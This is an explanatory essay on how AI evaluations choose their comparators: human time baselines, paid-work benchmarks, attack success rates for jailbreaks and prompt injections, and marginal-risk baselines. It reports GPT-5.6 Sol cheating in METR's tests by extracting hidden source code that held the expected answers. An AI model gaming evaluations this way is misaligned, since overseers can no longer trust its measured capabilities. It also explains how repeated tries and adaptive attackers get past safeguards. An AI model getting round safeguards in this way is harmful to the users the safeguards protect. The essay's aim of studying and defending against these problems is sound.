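METR's best-known measure uses human working time but doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than the AI's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

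METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)ᵇ]

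Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which that chance is 50%), and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter than h, and if b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

The professionals average about five years of relevant experience but have little or no background on the particular task. METR therefore suggests reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. Someone who already knows the project could be much faster.

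Suppose a project's maintainers work six times as fast as newcomers, so a job that takes a newcomer two hours takes a maintainer 20 minutes. If METR timed all its tasks with maintainers, every t would fall to a sixth of its value, and so would h. The model would pass and fail the same tasks, but its two-hour horizon would become a 20-minute one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, puts the gap between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist at as much as tenfold, which would reduce two hours to 12 minutes.

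This helps to explain how METR could chart rapid progress in 2025 and also find that AI slowed developers down. The tasks in its trial took two hours on average for people who knew the code, which at six to one is 12 hours for a newcomer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5, released the following August. Most of the trial's tasks may simply have been too long for the models of the time to do alone. (The developers were working alongside the AI, so the comparison is loose.)

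If everyone in the comparison group were six times as fast, the growth rate of time horizons would stay the same, because the horizons of old and new models would change by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

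METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if one person finishes a task in an hour and two others give up after four, it still counts as a one-hour task. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the growth rate.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

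Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's human sample "exceedingly small" and biased towards METR's peers. How motivated the people are also matters. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an alternative measure, the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years, which mostly means that the curves barely cross. A comment there reports that if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes. But the projected date for reaching human level moves only from early to late 2026.

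### The 2026 estimates

By 2026, the strongest models could do most of METR's tasks, so there were few failures left to show their limits. Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June had a further difficulty, because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results from the same set of runs:

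| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. All three use the same human times, so they differ only because METR scored the AI's attempts differently.

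Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warned that collecting such long human baselines could be impractical. METR has since extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. On these tasks, the comparator is what a knowledgeable colleague would find useful, and working time matters little.

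Data from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

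Naam takes this as evidence that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. Part of the gap could arise because the two sides count different people's hours. If company researchers work ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, that alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold. The rest could come from messier work, stricter judgements of success or errors in the extrapolation.

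The 80% standard also makes the company figure sound especially low. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure, but a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Two points are limited evidence for a curve, but they show that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's agents fail at a fair number of short tasks and succeed at a fair number of long ones.

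### Comparing AI with paid work

An employer also cares about the cost of the work and whether it is good enough to use. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

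These horizons depend on the assumed wage. At $75 an hour, the human improvements would cost half as much, so the AI would stop being the better buy at a lower budget, even with the same performance. The human cost also includes time spent on ideas that didn't work, which was most of the time for the contributors METR interviewed.

Two other benchmarks compare the finished product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Graders compare a model's output with a professional's. *GDPval* concluded in October 2025 that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark based on freelance projects, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published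 the same month. The benchmark counts a success only if the AI's output would be acceptable as paid work.

A model can do well by one of these rules and badly by the other. Suppose its work is acceptable on 80 jobs out of 100, but the professional's is always slightly better. The model passes 80% of the acceptance tests and wins none of the side-by-side comparisons. Now suppose the professional was in a hurry, and neither version is usable on 60 of the jobs. The model could win all 60 of those comparisons by being slightly less bad. It would then score at least 60% side by side and at most 40% on acceptance.

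The two benchmarks also use different jobs, so the gap between their scores can't show how much the choice of comparator matters. To find out, an evaluator would have to apply both rules to both sets of jobs. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| | Preferred or tied against a professional's work | Acceptable as paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational tasks | 50% | 40% |
| Freelance projects | 15% | 5% |

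The headline scores, 50% and 5%, differ by 45 points. Changing only the rule accounts for 10 of those points, and changing the jobs accounts for the other 35. The gap between real scores would rarely divide so neatly, because a stricter rule may lower scores more on one set of jobs than on the other.

Acceptance is the more useful measure for someone deciding whether to let AI try a job first. Suppose a professional needs eight hours to do the job and one hour to check the AI's attempt, and starts from scratch if the attempt is unusable. If the attempt is usable with probability q, the expected time is

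1 + 8 × (1 − q) hours

At q = 50%, the expected time is five hours, much less than doing the job without AI. At q = 10%, it is 8.2 hours, which is slightly more. The break-even q is 12.5%, the checking time divided by the time to do the job. A side-by-side win rate can't replace q, because the professional may reject an attempt that wins the comparison or use one that loses.

Patwardhan and colleagues compare models under human oversight with "unaided experts". This was a natural comparator in 2025, but METR's recruiting trouble suggests that fewer and fewer experts work without AI.

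### Shares of a human method's gain

Research has no standard client to accept or reject the work, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a published discovery as its comparator. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they have never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best result from recent leading models was 15% of SDPO's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

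This score is a share of an improvement:

share = (AI method's score − starting score) / (SDPO's score − starting score)

Multiplying the share by SDPO's own improvement gives the improvement over the starting point. For example, if the model being trained scored 50 at the start and 60 with SDPO (a 20% improvement), a 15% share would mean a score of 51.5, which is 3% better than the starting point. If SDPO had raised the score only to 52, the same share would mean 50.3, a difference that could easily be noise.

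Epoch's scale gives no credit for the starting point. If it simply divided one score by the other, then in the example where SDPO reaches 60, the best AI method's 51.5 would be 86% of the human method's score. That figure would be true but misleading, because doing nothing would have earned 83%.

The test does set a high bar, however, because SDPO is a success that its inventors thought worth publishing, and many human research projects produce no such result. It shows that the agents fell far short of a good human result, but not whether they did worse than a typical researcher would have. To find that out, Epoch would need to give several researchers the same starting point and budget, and count the ones whose ideas failed.

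## Choosing the attacker when testing safeguards

The human method in Epoch's test stayed the same whatever the AI agents did. In a safeguard test, however, the comparator is an attacker, who can study the safeguard, change tactics and try again.

Most published figures concern two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. The injection succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as though its user had given it.

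Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is the share of goals for which at least one attack works, not the share of attacks that work. Suppose testers try 50 attacks for each of 100 goals, and exactly one attack works for each of 80 goals and none works for the other 20. The attack success rate is 80%, although only 80 of the 5,000 attacks (1.6%) worked.

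To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know the attacker's goals, how many tries the attacker had at each, what the attacker knew about the defence, and who or what judged success. Changing any of the first three changes what the rate measures, while a poor judge makes the measurement inaccurate.

### Which requests count as harmful

Some tests count an attack as a success even when the request was hardly worth blocking. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 kinds of banned content. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

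The earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests only asked whether the model *could* do something. A high score on such a list may mostly show that a model answers reasonable questions.

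Differences between categories are also hard to interpret. If a test uses mild requests about adult content and extreme ones about hate speech, a model will look weaker on adult content even if its safeguards are equally good in both areas.

### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. The newer method scored 0.89 and the older one 0.31. But the newer method's developers had generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and used the most promising one, while they had generated only one answer to each request with the older method.

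The effect of extra tries is easy to work out. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, this is 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. A method that almost never works on a single try can therefore score close to 100% if the tester allows enough tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. The newer jailbreak may still be better, but we can't conclude that from scores of 0.89 and 0.31. A fairer test would give the older method 392 tries as well.

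Extra tries can also make an elaborate method look useful when repeating the plain request would work nearly as well. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to a Llama 2 model unaltered, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that counted as a success. The earlier comparison had reported 88% for the best of its 17 specialised methods, also with about 50 tries, and 31% for plain requests with one try. The best method therefore leads by 57 percentage points when plain requests get one try, but by about five when they get 50. The five-point gap is approximate because Chouldechova and colleagues couldn't use exactly the same judge, though they expect the judges to agree on most answers.

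Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar jump with the same model and a different set of 50 requests. No plain request succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries, according to the strictest of three judges. A refusal on one try is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing. Repeated plain requests serve as a control when testing a jailbreak, because they show how much of its success comes from persistence alone.

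The number of tries can reverse a comparison. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, method A beat method B 64% to 32% when A could produce up to 25 answers per request and B only one. When each could produce at most five, A lost 16% to 66%. The second setup also allowed A fewer separate searches, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries, which would show where one method overtakes another.

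### Why the formula overstates persistence

The formula assumes that every goal is equally easy to achieve. Real goals vary, so success usually rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The middle column gives results from the security firm Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies the formula to the single-try rate.

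| Tries | Reported success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

One possible explanation is that some goals were out of reach. If 63% of the goals had a 7.5% chance of success per try and the rest had none, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures might also fit, but in this one an attacker would gain almost nothing by trying each goal more than 100 times.

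The same average success rate can also come with very different risks. If 20 out of 100 goals always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether the attacker gets one try or 49. If every goal has a 20% chance per try, the single-try rate is also 20%, but nearly every goal succeeds within 49 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues changed the settings of two Llama 2 models, single-try success stayed at about 20% under most settings, but success within 49 tries varied a good deal.

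An attacker who can choose between versions of an attack also gets extra tries. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 versions of one attack on a small open model, with the same 100 harmful requests each time. The versions succeeded on 16% of requests on average, and the best succeeded on 81%. For every request, at least one version succeeded.

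Each of the three figures is accurate for a different attacker. An attacker who picks a version at random should expect 16%, one who knows which version is best should expect 81%, and one with time to try them all should expect 100%. Maple and colleagues argue that defenders should use the combined figure when deciding what to fix. That makes sense if failed tries have no consequences for the attacker, but the combined figure overstates the danger if the service bans people after a few suspicious requests.

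### Who decides that an attack worked

A test may produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually leave the judging to another AI model or to a simple program. Call the true success rate α. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per goal, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

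expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, so α is 0.5. The judge has a true-positive rate of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on system A, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on system B.

- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

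The judge's errors account for the whole difference that makes System B look clearly less safe than System A. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it is 80% on both systems. The judge correctly labels 76% of successes and 84% of failures on A, and 90% of successes and 70% of failures on B.

If testers know the judge's two error rates for a system, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

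α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both A and B, this is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance broken down by system and by attack method where necessary.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If no attack succeeds, α is zero and the expected measured rate equals the judge's false-positive rate. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a perfect safeguard would have an expected attack success rate of 1%. Extra tries make this worse. If the judge's errors were independent, 100 tries per goal would produce at least one false positive on 63% of goals.

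In practice, judges disagree far more than this. Nguyen and colleagues found that one type of attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a program that searched for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to an AI model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When they read 50 of the answers the attack produced, 31 only restated the request. These answers contained no refusal, so the program could count them as successes even though they would help nobody.

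A disagreement between judges doesn't alone show which one is wrong. In the experiment with 100 repeated requests, the program reported 100% success and the AI model 50%. The researchers' informal reading gave about 42%, which suggests that the AI model was much closer to the true rate.

The choice of judge can also change which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attack success rates were 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

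Prompt injections are often easier to judge than jailbreaks because success can be an action, such as sending a file to the wrong address. In Anthropic's tests of web-browsing agents, a program checks whether the harmful action took place. Readers of such tests can therefore worry less about the judge and more about the attacker.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that testers fix in advance, without regard to the defence they are testing. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence.

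Researchers learned how much this matters from image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the picture slightly, and many researchers proposed defences against this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine such defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven.

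The usual attacks relied on gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the picture would affect the classifier's output. Some defences hid or distorted the gradients, so these attacks failed. But pictures that would fool the classifier still existed, and attackers who understood the defence could find them in other ways. The low success rates in the original tests had shown only that one kind of attack didn't work, not that the classifier was robust.

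Adaptive testing then became the standard for such defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented thirteen whose creators had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each has to fit the defence.

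The thirteen defences were examples of different kinds, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all defences would fail. But they show that "tested against adaptive attacks" is a weak claim without details of who attacked and how hard they tried. People testing their own defence may have less reason to keep going once their attacks fail.

The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

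A static result should be a minimum for an adaptive attacker's success rate, given as many tries at each goal and a reliable judge, because that attacker can use every attack on the fixed list and then invent more. If 30% of old attacks succeed, the safeguard has a serious problem, but a new attack might still work even if none of the old ones do.

The attacker in a safeguard test can fall anywhere between a fixed list of attacks and someone who knows everything about the safeguard. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes two tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that improves with practice. For coding tasks, Shade practised on earlier models and then attacked the new one. For tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, Anthropic says Shade practised directly on the test cases.

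The coding test might therefore make a new model look more resistant to attack than it is, because Shade was adapted to the weaknesses of older models. With extended reasoning on, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. On the computer tasks, it fell slightly more, from 7.14% to 0.54%, so the coding improvement is less likely to be only a result of Shade's adaptation to older models.

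### Counting tries and counting scenarios

The Opus 5 card gives both the share of tries that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one try did. These are the results with extended reasoning on:

| Type of task | Tries per scenario | Successful tries | Scenarios broken | Successful tries with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
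| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate per try in coding and computer use, but the roughly 45 coding successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, while the roughly 15 computer-use successes all came from one. Anthropic could perhaps remove most of the computer-use risk by fixing one weakness, but the coding risk needs a broader fix.

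The better measure depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs one particular agent to leak a file can keep trying until it does, so the scenario count is the better guide. The share of successful tries is more useful when an attacker sends the same hidden instruction to thousands of people and needs only a few of their agents to obey. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per try on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker who reached 1,000 agents would succeed about twice on average. The results would be uneven, though, because an instruction that works on one copy of a model will often work on others.

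Anthropic calls the conditions of its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. Shade can practise on the scenarios and try many times, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each extra try makes detection more likely. This is a good reason to expect lower success rates outside the tests. But a real attacker might spend months on one valuable target, which no pre-release test can reproduce.

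### One safeguard, several headlines

Anthropic's strongest protection for browsing is called auto mode. It combines probes, which look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. For Opus 4.8, the card supports four different figures from the same 129 scenarios:

| What is counted | Without added safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tries | 31.5% | 0.08% |
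| Scenarios broken within ten tries | 63% | 0.8% |

The largest figure is about 800 times the smallest. A VentureBeat headline said that attackers had hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. A headline using the 0.08% figure would have been just as accurate.

The table leaves out people who use Claude Cowork, the product in the test, without auto mode. Cowork always runs the probes, so the risk for these users probably lies between the two columns. Anthropic omitted this middle configuration to compare the bare model with the safest option.

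No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode evidently accounts for most of that result, although The Decoder credits the model in its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With auto mode on, no attack on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded either, compared with 29.7% of tries without added safeguards, and attackers broke only one scenario against Opus 4.8. Without added safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the scenarios against Opus 5, so a company that runs it in its own software without comparable protection shouldn't expect every attack to fail.

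With auto mode, no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but some could still succeed in similar ones. If a safeguard fails in a share r of similar scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on r of roughly 3 / n, or 2.3% for 129 scenarios. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic says that professional attackers wrote the attacks and that it kept the scenarios out of training, but it doesn't say whether the attackers could practise against auto mode. If they couldn't, the attacks were adaptive towards the model but closer to static towards the safeguard.

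Willison (2026), a software developer, made a similar point about a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. Willison accepted that training had made these attacks much harder, but still advised against using agents where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. By the same rule, 6,000 independent failures would imply a success rate below about 0.05% for similar attempts, but that bound would not apply to better attacks.

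The success rate of attacks can depend as much on the type of task as on the safeguard. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards, resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 tries. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th try, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later test had 14 scenarios, so the safeguards' apparent benefit after 200 tries may reflect a difference of three scenarios.

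Developers' own figures are also hard to compare with outside tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's card reports a 20.0% success rate against the same model within 15 tries on the Gray Swan benchmark. The number of tries could explain most of that gap, since the benchmark's single-try rate was 3.1%. OpenAI also reports a rate of only about 0.05% for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. A reader who takes this as the model's "prompt injection rate" would miss that hidden instructions succeed more often.

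The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A low attack success rate is evidence about the specific cases tested.

### What a fixed list is good for

Static tests are still useful because they are cheap to run and anyone with the list of attacks can repeat them. A developer can run the same thousand attacks after every change to a model. If 10 succeeded last week and 40 succeed today, the change has probably weakened the safeguards, and the developer knows which attacks to examine. Adaptive testing is poorly suited to tracking such changes, because a higher success rate may only mean that the latest attackers were more skilled or had more time.

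A developer still has to allow for chance. In one computer-use setting, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic turned its probes on. That was one extra success in 2,800 tries, and Anthropic treats the difference as noise.

A fixed list of attacks also becomes less useful over time. Developers can train models to resist those attacks, and scores then improve even if new attacks work as well as before. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its recent models all scored at or near the maximum, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. According to the card for Opus 5, fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

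How testers collect attacks can also make a static comparison unfair. Gray Swan's newer benchmark uses prompt injections from public competitions in which people attacked particular models. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that models from the competitions usually score worse because people often tailored the attacks to them. An attack written for one model is adaptive for that model but static for every other. Anthropic therefore now leaves out the targeted models, which makes the comparison fairer but excludes some older models.

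The benchmark also changed between the two cards, from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The tested system changed too, because Anthropic began to require outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. These classifiers send some requests to Opus 4.8, so the score partly reflects an older model. Someone comparing scores from the two cards can't tell how much of the difference comes from the new model. To track progress, Anthropic would need to run the old and new systems on the same scenarios and attacks under the same rules.

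A developer can keep a static test useful by adding the attacks that adaptive testers discover, as Gray Swan does after its competitions. If the developer also keeps earlier versions of the test unchanged, it can still compare each release with the previous one.

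## Choosing the baseline for added risk

Comparing a model with its previous version can show that the model or its safeguards have got worse. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much danger it would add, which depends on what would exist without it.

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, such as the chance that someone uses AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack this year. Marginal risk is the part that a model adds to a stated baseline:

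marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible baselines, including the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model, a competitor's model and a world where the attacker has no AI model. In the invented figures below, 12% of people who attempt a dangerous task would succeed with a new model's help.

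| Baseline | Success under the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10 points |
| The technology of 2023 | 4% | 8 points |
| The developer's previous model | 9% | 3 points |
| The most helpful competing model | 11.5% | 0.5 points |

The success rate with the new model is 12% in every row. A company willing to accept an increase of up to one percentage point could release the model under the last baseline but not under the others.

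The 3 points in the third row show how quickly one company's product is becoming more dangerous, but they overstate the risk the release adds, because attackers could already get more help from a competing model. The 0.5-point figure is accurate for an attacker who knows about the competing model and can use it.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which type they meant. Their example of a pre-AI baseline, a world with only 2023-level technology, has the ambiguity noted earlier, since GPT-4 was already out that year.

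In AI, the idea of marginal risk became more widely used during the debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), cited by both Williams and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues, examined how much risk such models add beyond that of existing technology. Developers have since applied the same reasoning to models they keep on their own servers.

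### What company frameworks compare with

A developer's safety framework sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond to them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or by implication, to the risk of their own models relative to competitors'.

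The six statements differ a good deal in strength. OpenAI had a section on when it might adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. Amazon compared its models only with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include other companies' models. A clause that permits weaker safeguards does not show that a company has ever used it.

Four of the six have published new documents since then. The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026). It also covers two OpenAI documents that apply side by side, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

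| Company | Comparator for a model's capabilities | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel biological and chemical weapons | Can help to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, with extra approval |
| OpenAI | The tools available in 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | Can justify adjusting safeguards, under several conditions |
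| Google | The last version that had a full assessment, when deciding whether to assess again | Count when Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable |
| Meta | The threat scenario, and how far the model would "substantially contribute" to it | Form part of a "reference class" that Meta tests for comparison |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed year as the baseline when deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, but both can consider the current market when deciding what to do about it. A model can therefore cross a threshold because it is far more helpful than the tools of 2021, yet get weaker safeguards because a rival's model is equally helpful but poorly protected.

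OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, but OpenAI assumes that people have "unlimited access" to that year's tools, which makes the comparison a little more demanding. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is more recent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a threshold equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline.

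The clause about rivals that OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

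The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company's reason was that the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds to classify its new Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

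Anthropic's policy has moved further towards marginal risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In the 2026 version, Anthropic explains that the earlier promise applied whatever other developers did, and that it can no longer make such a promise alone. That account makes the old policy sound stricter than it was. The 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk.

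The new policy does require Anthropic to publish an assessment every three to six months of the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic must say when it considers that risk significant, even if its own marginal contribution is small. If it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve. The Trust is a body that Anthropic briefs on risk and that approves its outside reviewers. These rules make a marginal-risk argument visible and harder to use, but they don't set a level of absolute risk at which the company has to stop.

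Anthropic also lets competitors' safety measures raise its own standard. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall protection and to delay its own models until it does.

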